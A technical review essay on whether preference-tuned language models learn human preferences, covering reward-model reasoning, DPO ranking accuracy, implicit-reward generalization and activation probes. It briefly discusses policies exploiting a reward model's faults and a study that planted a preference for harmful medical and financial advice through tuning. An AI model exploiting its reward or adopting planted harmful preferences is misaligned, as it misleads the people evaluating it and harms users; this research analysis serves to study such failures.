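A good tuned policy does not show that its reward model learned what people want. Malik and colleagues obtained similar policies from reward models whose scores on RewardBench 2 differed by almost 20 points. At least some of those reward models must have ranked many answers in the wrong order without visibly harming the policy.

A policy can also improve with a reward that isn't derived from the preference data. Lai and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B using an untouched copy of the model as the judge. The tuned model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 58.1, with most of the gain in general conversation. The copy could already judge answers well enough from its earlier training to provide a useful reward.

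How a study measures the tuned model's quality also affects what its results show. Malik and colleagues measured mostly skills such as maths and coding, where a policy can improve without learning anything about taste, tone or what people disagree on. Razin and colleagues, like Shang and colleagues, used another reward model as the standard, and a policy could score well by exploiting that model's faults. Votes on Chatbot Arena come closest to human preference, but they measure how often people prefer the policy's own answers, not whether the policy ranks other answers as people do.

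A poor policy also doesn't prove that the reward orders outputs incorrectly. The reward with small differences between scores matched the standard's ordering perfectly, but training on it still gave worse results than training on the other rewards in the time available.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before they choose an answer, so researchers can compare the reasons as well as the verdicts. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but the reason it writes out is that the sympathetic answer has bullet points.

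To measure this, they used Gemini 3 Pro to prepare a reference explanation for each pair and to check whether a judge's explanation named the same decisive points. Two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy:

| Measure | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Correct verdicts, RewardBench 2 pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Correct verdicts, PPE human part | 65.1% | 65.2% |
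| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, PPE human part | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B with each of two judges. The reward rose steadily both times, but the policy tuned with RRM-32B collapsed on the benchmarks while the other kept improving. Across all the judges they used for tuning, the policy's quality correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's share of correct verdicts, but at 0.92 to 0.96 with its share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned.

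The contrast depends heavily on the one collapse. Among the other six judges, the paper's scores give a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81 for correct verdicts and 0.81 to 0.92 for correct verdicts with sound reasons. Requiring sound reasons still improves the prediction, but the advantage is uncertain with so few judges. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for PPE and RewardBench 2 after seeing the label, so they may not be the voters' reasons.

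*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge model's reasons with those people gave. HelpSteer3's annotators had explained their choices, and GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The judge named its five main reasons, and another language model matched them one to one with the human points. The researchers call the average share of human points matched "rationale consistency".

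In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The annotator rejected one answer because it broke the limit and left out the name. OpenAI's o3 checked the length and the name, and found three of the annotator's four points. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer but found none of the four points. It instead praised the answer's emojis and its heading, which claimed that the advertisements were short enough. Across the test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of 19 models found about 40% of the annotators' points.

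Training a Qwen3 judge on verdicts alone lowered its consistency from 25% to 21% and raised the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts, and in proportion to how well its reasons matched the annotator's, consistency rose to 37%. A policy tuned with this judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one tuned with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

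Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide different goals, and nothing in these experiments suggests hidden goals. Training a judge only on verdicts does not reward the slower work of checking each answer.

Comparing a judge's reasons with an annotator's is a more direct test of whether the judge has learned the annotator's preferences than comparing their verdicts, since two people can choose the same answer because they want different things. But a judge may give good reasons other than the annotator's, and annotators don't always know what swayed them. A judge's written reasons may also justify a choice it would have made anyway. A stronger test would be to edit an answer, for example by removing its bullet points, and see whether the verdict changes, as in the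 editing experiments on shortcuts.

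## Whether the tuned model ranks preferred answers higher

The most direct way to check whether a policy has taken on the ordering in the labels is to compare the probabilities it gives to the two answers in each pair. The comparison is easiest in logarithms. Call the difference the log-probability gap:

$$g = \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x)$$

The gap is measured in nats. A gap of 1 nat means that the preferred answer is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a gap above zero. The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward is the share of pairs whose gap is larger in the tuned model than in the reference model.

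Suppose the gap is −20 in the reference model and −15 after tuning. The implicit reward is now higher for the preferred answer, because tuning made that answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. But the tuned model still ranks the pair wrongly, since the rejected answer remains about 3.3 million times as likely as the preferred one. If tuning instead shrinks a gap from +20 to +15, the model still ranks the pair correctly, but the implicit reward favors the rejected answer.

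Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because a model generates answers according to its probabilities, not how much tuning changed them. The implicit reward, which measures that change, is a better indicator of what the policy learned from the labels, because ranking accuracy also depends on how the reference model ranked the answers before tuning.

### Open models of 2023 and 2024

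Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models on up to 1,000 pairs from each of six datasets. For four of the models, the results include both the tuned version and an earlier one. The table uses length-normalized probabilities, calculated by dividing each answer's log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer.

| Model, before → after tuning | HH-RLHF, test | SHP, test | AlpacaFarm |
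|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → DPO version | 51.8% → 51.4% | 44.4% → 45.3% | 53.2% → 53.4% |
| Zephyr 7B → DPO version | 49.5% → 50.9% | 43.9% → 42.5% | 54.5% → 54.3% |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 52.1% → 52.0% | 44.9% → 43.9% | 53.0% → 53.4% |
| Gemma 7B → Instruct | 51.9% → 52.5% | 43.0% → 44.1% | 53.6% → 55.6% |

The tuned models all score below 60% here, where guessing would score 50%, and none differs from its earlier version by more than two points. On UltraFeedback, a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order. The tuned models did so for 2.5% to 3.5% of prompts, compared with 4.2% for guessing. Only Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, a machine-made dataset, produced high scores, with three of the four tuned models above 94%. Llama 2 already scored 93.6% there before tuning, so the high scores are weak evidence about the effect of preference tuning.

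This comparison can't show that a model failed to learn the labels it was tuned on. The training data for many of the models is undocumented, so Chen and colleagues don't know which datasets resemble the data each model was tuned on. A model tuned on one group's preferences may have learned them well and still score poorly on a dataset labeled by Reddit votes.

### The ranking that perfect training would give

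A fairer standard than 100% is the ranking that perfect training would produce, given the reference model. The condition for a correct ranking in the first section becomes simpler in logarithms. If a share α of people prefer *y<sub>w</sub>*, the gap after perfect training is

$$g^* = g_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Perfect training therefore adds a fixed amount to the gap, and the tuned model ranks a pair correctly if that amount exceeds the reference model's error. With 75% agreement and β at 0.1, the amount is ln 3 / 0.1, or about 11 nats. This is enough to correct a pair that the reference model has wrong by 10 nats, but not one that it has wrong by 12.

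| Share who prefer the answer | Largest error corrected, β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 11.0 nats | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 22.0 nats | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 99.9% | 69.1 nats | 6.9 | 0.69 |

Chen and colleagues calculated this ideal ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm, which has several people's votes on each pair. They didn't know β for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the lowest, median and highest results. They call the difference between the measured accuracy and the median ideal accuracy the alignment gap.

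| Model | Measured, normalized | Ideal, normalized | Measured, raw | Ideal, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% |

The gaps run from 19 points for Gemma with normalization to 59 for Llama 2 without it. Zephyr's normalized gap is 44 points.

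The ideal figures are probably too high, though. When all four annotators chose the same answer, Chen and colleagues treated the preference as about 99.9% to 0.1%. But if only 84% of people prefer an answer, about half of four-person panels will still choose it unanimously. At β = 0.1, an 84% preference can correct an error of about 17 nats, compared with 69 for a 99.9% preference.

The normalized ideal also adds a whole-answer quantity to a per-token one. Perfect training changes the log-probability gap between whole answers, but the calculation adds that change to the gap per token. Suppose two answers have 200 tokens each, and the reference model favors the dispreferred one by 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats in total. With β at 1 and near-unanimous labels, perfect training shifts the gap by 6.9 nats toward the preferred answer, so the model still favors the dispreferred one by 13.1 nats.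 The normalized formula adds 6.9 to −0.1 and counts the pair as correctly ranked.

The raw figures are hard to explain too. At β = 10, even a 99.9% preference corrects an error of only 0.69 nats. Zephyr's reference model ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly, so an ideal accuracy of 90% would mean it misranked nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.69 nats. Two whole answers seldom have probabilities that close. The tuned models may still fall well short of what perfect training would achieve, but 44 points is not a reliable measure of the gap.

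### How far the loss must fall to flip a pair

The same algebra shows why DPO can make steady progress on its loss without correcting rankings. The loss on one pair is −log σ(β(*g* − *g*<sub>ref</sub>)). Before training the two gaps are equal, so every pair starts at −log σ(0), which is ln 2 or 0.693. If the reference model has the pair wrong by *c* nats, the ranking becomes right when the gap reaches zero, and at that point the loss is

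$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

With β at 0.1, the thresholds are:

| Reference model's error | Loss at which the ranking flips | Preference the policy then implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.644 | 52% |
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 62% |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 73% |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 99% |

In the example where the gap moves from −20 to −15, the loss falls by almost a third, from 0.693 to 0.474, but it would have to fall to 0.127 for the ranking to flip. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly needs no reduction in loss.

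Chen and colleagues read these thresholds as a flaw in DPO, but the last column suggests a milder view. A policy that corrects a 20-nat ranking error implies that at least 88% of people favor the preferred answer. If the true share is 75%, a policy that leaves the pair misranked has recovered the preference better than one that corrects it.

A related method, identity preference optimization, trains each gap to exceed the reference model's by exactly 1/(2τ), where the developer chooses τ. With τ at 0.1, the target increase is 5 nats. If the reference model ranks a pair wrong by 6 nats, training can reach a loss of zero with the pair still ranked wrong.

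Chen and colleagues tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO, three times each. They tracked 1,000 of the training pairs, sorting them by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that were initially ranked incorrectly had been corrected when validation loss reached its lowest point, which is where a developer would normally stop. The implicit reward kept improving on most pairs, but mainly by widening the gap between answers that were already ranked correctly. Rankings improved substantially only long after the policy had begun to overfit.

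This is stronger evidence than the survey of open models, because it tests models against the labels used to train them. It still comes from small, old models and one dataset. HH-RLHF has a single label per pair, so the researchers couldn't calculate how many of the wrong pairs perfect training would have flipped. Some labels are also mistakes, and a policy that didn't flip those pairs ranked them correctly. The pairs with the largest reference-model errors were much longer than the easy ones, which tended to have a clearly better preferred answer.

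### Does length explain the low scores?

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so every added token makes the answer less likely. If the model gives each token a probability of one half on average, an answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of about −69 and one of 150 tokens has about −104, which is 35 nats lower because of length alone. A 75% preference for the longer answer at β = 0.1 offsets only 11 of those nats.

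Annotators often prefer the longer answer, so raw ranking accuracy can fall well below 50% even if the model has learned their preferences. This fits the raw scores of about 46% on HH-RLHF and 23% to 24% on the SHP test pairs. Length normalization raises them to about 52% and 44%, so length explains much of the low SHP score, but not why the normalized scores barely change with tuning.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to sample answers from the normalized probabilities, so the normalized ranking doesn't describe a model that can write answers. The raw ranking describes the real model, but it compares two exact strings that the model will almost certainly never write. A model could write sympathetic answers 90% of the time, spread over thousands of wordings, and still give one particular sympathetic answer a lower probability than one particular cold one.

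Another defence is that developers keep the policy near the reference model, so they should expect it to keep many of that model's rankings. The ideal ranking already allows for this, since it includes the reference model and β. The defence therefore depends on how much of the alignment gap would remain with a better estimate of the ideal. It is stronger for the flip experiment, which has no ideal figure.

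Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy because it motivated the design of many tuning methods and reveals something about how they work, not as a measure of a model's quality. They point out that a model could achieve high ranking accuracy by becoming a good classifier of preference pairs and still write badly. Their experiments show that tuning seldom reorders the probabilities of the labelled answers, but the growing implicit rewards are evidence that the policy did learn something from the labels. The paper's title, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, is therefore easy to misread as a claim that the policy learned nothing from them.

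### Ranking accuracy against win rate

If a policy learned the preference, people should also like the answers it writes more. Chen and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4 compare answers from the tuned Pythia model with those of the reference model on 500 training prompts. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test data was still falling then, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the drop in win rate.

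They then changed how strongly the reference model influences the loss, using a weight γ:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g - \gamma\,g_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big]$$

In the DPO loss, γ sets the weight of the reference model's term, and ordinary DPO uses a γ of 1. When γ is 0, the loss no longer depends on the reference model, and any loss below 0.693 means the model ranks the pair correctly. Across nine values of γ from 0 to 2, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when γ was 1.25 or more. They did not move together in policies whose weights were further from the reference model's.

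Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the gaps too far damages the writing ability the model gained in its original training. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the gap. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability goes from −100 to −110 and the rejected answer's from −95 to −125. The gap goes from −5 to +15, which corrects the ranking, but the preferred answer becomes 22,000 times less likely, and the lost probability goes to other text that no annotator compared.

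Later methods take opposite approaches to wrongly ranked pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, cite the finding that DPO rarely corrects such pairs and give them less weight, so training concentrates on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, give them more weight. Both methods beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, so a better win rate doesn't show that a method improved the policy by correcting rankings.

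Deng and colleagues report both measures for two versions of Llama-3-8B. They also tested SimPO, which uses length-normalized probabilities. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Starting model and method | Ranking accuracy, UltraFeedback | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 64.7% | 18.2% |
| Base, SimPO | 78.1% | 22.0% |
| Base, AMaPO | 77.3% | 26.4% |
| Instruct, DPO | 79.2% | 40.3% |
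| Instruct, SimPO | 84.5% | 44.7% |
| Instruct, AMaPO | 84.0% | 46.1% |

DPO has the lowest ranking accuracy and the lowest win rate, but AMaPO has a higher win rate than SimPO despite slightly lower ranking accuracy. When Deng and colleagues varied β in their own method, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together until β was about 3, then both fell. Chen and colleagues, however, found that the two measures diverged over the course of training.

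The ranking accuracies in the table are far above 60%, but they were measured on held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. Raw and length-normalized rankings also aren't equivalent when the two answers differ in length, though Deng and colleagues treat them as if they were. SimPO and AMaPO train the normalized ranking directly, so they would have an advantage if the test used it. On RM-Bench, where style can favour the right or the wrong answer, the DPO-tuned base model ranked 91.6% of the easy comparisons correctly but only 15.0% of the hard ones, so its ranking evidently followed style much more closely than correctness.

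### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

A policy that ranks many answers wrongly could still have learned the preference in its implicit reward, so researchers need to test the implicit reward on new answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that DPO's implicit reward generalizes less well than a separately trained reward model. This was puzzling because developers can train both from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss.

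Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each kind of model calculates the reward. An explicit reward model takes the activations for the whole answer, a list of numbers *h*, and multiplies them by a list of learned weights. If training changes only those weights, one step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer in proportion to

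$$h_{\text{other}}\cdot\big(h_w - h_l\big)$$

The other answer's reward rises if its activations are more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's. Activations tend to reflect meaning, so the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer also rises, even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward depends on the probability of each token, and there a paraphrase can lose. For a token *a* in the new answer and a token *b* in the preferred one, Razin and colleagues show that the sign of the effect depends on

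$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - p(a\mid\text{context of } b) - p(b\mid\text{context of } a) + \sum_v p(v\mid\text{context of } a)\,p(v\mid\text{context of } b)$$

Suppose that in both contexts the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.5, "Sure" with 0.4 and a third word with 0.1. The sum at the end is then 0.42. If the preferred answer and the new answer both have "Yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, and similar activations raise the new answer's reward. If the new answer has "Sure" instead, ρ is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, and similar activations lower its reward, because training that makes "Yes" more likely makes "Sure" less likely.

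Razin and colleagues produced this failure in an experiment. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained four small language models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Training had tied the implicit rewards to the original wording and, in effect, reversed the preference for paraphrases.

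The difference is smaller with realistic data. The researchers trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and separately on RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong maths solutions. They tested the models on pairs similar to the training data, on pairs with familiar content in different words, and on pairs about other subjects. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 produced the different wording by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French or Spanish.

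| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same content, different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Similar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths in different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

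The implicit reward does worse mainly when the wording changes. Razin and colleagues include held-out UltraFeedback pairs in this category because they resemble the training pairs in content but use different words. When the subject changes, the implicit reward is sometimes better, by ten points in one case, and the researchers leave the reason open. Their proofs assume that training doesn't change the activations, and the strictest also assumes single-token answers. They made neither assumption in their experiments and still found the pattern the theory predicts.

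The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that a policy tuned with DPO might judge answers less well because it also has to write them, which may be harder. They trained Pythia 1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. The DPO-tuned policy never produced a valid route when asked to write one.

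An implicit reward measures only how much tuning has changed an answer's probability relative to the reference model. A policy can give every correct answer an implicit reward at least δ higher than every wrong one while raising the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ is 1 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, the tuned model may still need more than 10<sup>15</sup> attempts to write one. A policy can therefore have near-perfect reward accuracy and still almost never produce the answers the labels favour.

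### What newer experiments add

No published study appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' comparison of measured and ideal rankings on models released in 2025 or 2026. Two papers from October 2026 report work similar to parts of that comparison, but on somewhat older open models.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, tuned several models on rankings of five answers instead of pairs. They also proved a version of the ideal-ranking condition for whole lists. This version requires that, for each neighbouring pair the reference model orders wrongly, β must not exceed the difference in implicit reward divided by the reference model's error in nats.

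The table shows the length-normalized ranking accuracy of two models before and after tuning with β set to 0.1. It also shows how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred the tuned smaller model's answers to those of the untuned version.

| Method | Ranking accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ranking accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Win rate, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.6% | 67.9% | – |
| DPO for ranked lists | 52.2% | 68.5% | 56.5% |
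| Mallows-RCPO | 51.9% | 69.1% | 58.8% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 55.4% | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 56.6% | 69.8% | 70.1% |

The larger model ranked about two thirds of the pairs correctly before any preference tuning, and no tuning method raised that by more than about two percentage points. This agrees with the earlier finding that a policy's ranking comes mostly from its reference model. The smaller model gained up to eight points, but its win rates don't closely follow its ranking accuracy. The version with the best ranking accuracy won 70.1% of comparisons, while another with slightly lower accuracy won 81.2%.

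These labels came from a Skywork reward model, so the experiment tests whether a policy recovers that model's ordering, not people's. Haldar and colleagues kept only prompts where neighbouring answers had well-separated scores, which should have made the ordering easier to learn. But only 1,675 prompts remained for training, and each policy went through them once.

However, even a small training set can produce large changes. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful advice about either medicine or finance, then compared the length-normalized probabilities of the harmful and harmless answers in each of 799 test pairs covering eight subjects.

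| Training | Harmful answer ranked first, medical pairs | Harmful answer ranked first, financial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Separate reward model | 87.6% | 95.5% |

Before tuning, the model ranked the harmless answer first in 75.2% of the test pairs. DPO on the medical pairs cut this to 33.2%, so it must have flipped at least 56% of the test pairs that the model had ranked that way. DPO on the financial pairs flipped at least 62%. Chen and colleagues' finding that fewer than 10% of wrongly ranked pairs flip is therefore not a general limit on DPO.

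The labels in this experiment follow one simple rule, while those in HH-RLHF mix many people's judgements of many qualities. A consistent rule can move all the pairs in the same direction, which may be why so many flipped. The supervised fine-tuning produced more than half of the change, although it only trains a model to imitate example answers, without showing it comparisons. So much of the new ranking may reflect a general shift towards harmful text more than anything learned from comparing answers.

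The reward models adopted the planted preference more fully than the policies did, by 21 to 24 points. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* cautions that the two figures measure different things, because reward models are meant to produce scores, while policies are not meant to express likelihood ratios. Repeating Chen and colleagues' comparison on current models would avoid that problem by comparing each policy with its own ideal. It would require several labels per pair, the β used in tuning and access to the reference model's probabilities.

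## Testing what a tuned model has learned internally

The probabilities a policy assigns to two answers show which one it ranks higher, but not how it arrives at the ranking. To find out, researchers examine the policy's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text.

The usual tool is a probe, a small predictor trained on the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. A typical probe takes the activations *h* for an answer and estimates the chance that the answer has some property, such as politeness:

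$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Training the probe adjusts only *w* and *b*. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain easily readable information about the property, though the model may not use it. A linear probe trained on preference pairs is in effect a reward model built on a frozen language model, so its accuracy also depends on what the probe learned from the labels.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes them as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It computes the features *f* from the activations and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

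$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_D f, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert f\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss keeps the rebuilt activations close to the originals, and the second pushes most features to zero. One feature may then respond to film titles and another to criticism. The autoencoder learns these features from the activations, whereas Revel and colleagues chose the features for their regressions on reward scores in advance.

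### Learned feedback patterns

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used both tools to test whether tuned models had learned the preferences behind their feedback. They define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations, caused by tuning, that improves the model's performance on the tuning task.

In their main experiment, the researchers planted a preference for positive words. They used VADER, a list of words that people rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings averaged for each word. The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings divided by 5, limited to between −10 and 10. A text whose only rated words were "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) would earn 1.2. The researchers used PPO to tune three very small models, of 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film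 reviews with text that earned this reward.

They then compared each model's weights before and after tuning and picked the five layers that had changed most. (Pythia-70m has six layers, so this left out only one.) They trained sparse autoencoders on these layers' activations and used the autoencoders' reconstructions of those activations in the next steps.

To get training data for the probe, they wrote triples of texts such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The probe's target for "great" was the distance between its activations, *a*, and those for "okay". The target for "awful" was its distance from "okay" with a minus sign:

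$$\Delta^+ = \lVert a_{\text{great}} - a_{\text{okay}}\rVert, \qquad \Delta^- = -\lVert a_{\text{awful}} - a_{\text{okay}}\rVert$$

Marks and colleagues trained a linear regression probe to predict these targets from a word's activations. They rescaled the targets to the reward's range and compared the probe's predictions with the VADER ratings. They interpret a mismatch as a sign that the pattern the model learned differs from the feedback. For GPT-Neo-125m, for example, the probe predicted −0.81 for "precious", whose VADER rating is 2.7.

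As a further check, the researchers had GPT-4 describe the autoencoders' features and pick out those that seemed related to the tuning task. They then set these features to zero and measured the reward again.

| Model | Rank correlation with VADER | p-value | Correct sign, positive words | Correct sign, negative words | Average reward before → after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% | 2.07 → 1.96 |
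| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% | 1.95 → 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% | 1.43 → 1.43 |
| Untrained regression | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – | – |

In two other tasks, Marks and colleagues used DPO to tune these models and the larger Gemma-2b, once on HH-RLHF and once on a dataset in which toxic answers are preferred. They used Llama-3-8B to grade HH-RLHF test texts for toxicity, danger and bias, and made good, neutral and bad rewrites of those texts. The probe only had to classify each text as the rewarded or the penalized kind, and it was right at least 99.8% of the time for every model.

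### What the probe results support

Marks and colleagues call the result for Pythia-160m a strongly significant correlation, but the correlation is weak. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0.093 means that the probe ordered about 55% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The p-value measures only how unusual a correlation this large would be if there were no relationship. With three models tested, at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. In an appendix restricted to negative words, they also describe two correlations with p-values of 0.078 and 0.081 as significant.

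The correlations are also hard to reconcile with the sign results. If half the words were positive and half negative, getting 82% and 91% of the signs right should produce a correlation of about 0.35, even with random order within each half. For GPT-Neo-125m, the model with the lowest correlation, 28 of the 30 sample words printed in the paper have the right sign. The two measures may come from different word lists, or from a list with far more words of one sign than the other.

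Marks and colleagues suggest that word-level rewards are too fine-grained for a linear regression on five layers to recover. They also found that the probe's errors were smaller on words that the tuned model writes often. This could mean that the model never learned the rewards for rare words, or that the probe had fewer examples of rare words to learn from.

A more basic problem is that the probe's targets come from the activations. A distance is never negative, so the researchers' choice of which text counts as positive determines the sign of every target. A probe that gets the signs right has learned to tell praise from criticism, a distinction any competent language model must represent to some extent. The size of the target is also an unreliable measure of reward, since "sublime" may lie further from "okay" than "great" does because it is a rare word.

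The toxicity task shows that two-way accuracy depends little on what the model was tuned to do. Marks and colleagues built its test texts the same way as the HH-RLHF ones, but swapped the labels because this tuning rewarded toxic answers. Accuracy was nearly perfect for models tuned in either direction. A probe can learn to classify toxic texts as "rewarded" or "penalized", depending on its labels, as long as the activations distinguish toxic texts from harmless ones. Here, a single direction separated most of the texts and accounted for 97% of the variance in the probe's inputs.

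The removal test is better evidence, because it changes the model and measures the effect. Removing the features GPT-4 had picked lowered average reward by 5% in one model, 13% in another and not at all in the third. Most of the reward therefore didn't depend on those features. The paper doesn't compare these results with removing the same number of randomly chosen features, so even the 13% loss may reflect general damage to the model.

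### Probing the model before tuning

The paper defines a learned feedback pattern as something that tuning changed, so finding one requires taking the same measurement on the model before tuning. Marks and colleagues report no such probe, and their only baseline, a regression with random weights, tests whether training the probe helps rather than the effect of tuning the model.

A missing control is to train a new autoencoder and a new probe on the untuned model, using the same texts and layers. If accuracy were again 99.9%, the information was present before tuning. If accuracy were higher after tuning, that would be evidence that tuning had added information or made it easier to extract. Another control would be to tune a copy of the model on the reversed reward. If the probe's predictions for single words stayed the same, it would be detecting properties of the language rather than the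 feedback.

The paper compares the tuned and untuned models only once, in a side experiment with a different reward. GPT-4 described 21 of 50 features from the tuned Pythia-70m as detecting opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 from the untuned model. A difference of that size could be due to chance, and the sample texts were film reviews, which influences the descriptions. Marks and colleagues say these counts cannot show that the model has properly internalized the reward.

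Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) later ran the control on real preference pairs in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models before and after tuning. Accuracy was mostly similar, though slightly higher before tuning for Llama and slightly higher after tuning for Gemma and Qwen. It varied much more between datasets, peaking above 75% on Nectar, another preference collection, but levelling off around 60% on HH-RLHF.

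A probe on Llama 2 still reached 78.3%, although the model came out four months before Nectar and so could not have memorized its labels. So a model that has never seen the preference data already represents much of what a linear probe needs to predict the labels. The 60% accuracy on HH-RLHF is far below the 99.9% that Marks and colleagues obtained with rewrites of texts from the same dataset. Telling a good rewrite from a bad one is far easier than predicting which of two ordinary answers a person chose.

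Trained reward models have matched over 72% of the dataset's helpfulness labels, although Galatolo and Beloucif describe 60% as close to the ceiling because annotators agree about 63% of the time. Further training can extract a good deal of information that a fixed linear readout misses.

They also asked the models directly which answer was better. No model scored above 51.2% on HH-RLHF, although probes on the activations reached 57% to 62%. A model's stated judgement can therefore leave out information that its activations contain. Using activations to predict what the model would do is just as unsafe.

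Tuning did seem to change the distance between the average activations for preferred and rejected answers. They moved up to 40% further apart after tuning on standard datasets, but closer together on PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that tuning erases preferences unlike those it was based on. But their evidence is the distance between these averages, and on the standard datasets the probes did not become consistently more accurate as that distance grew.

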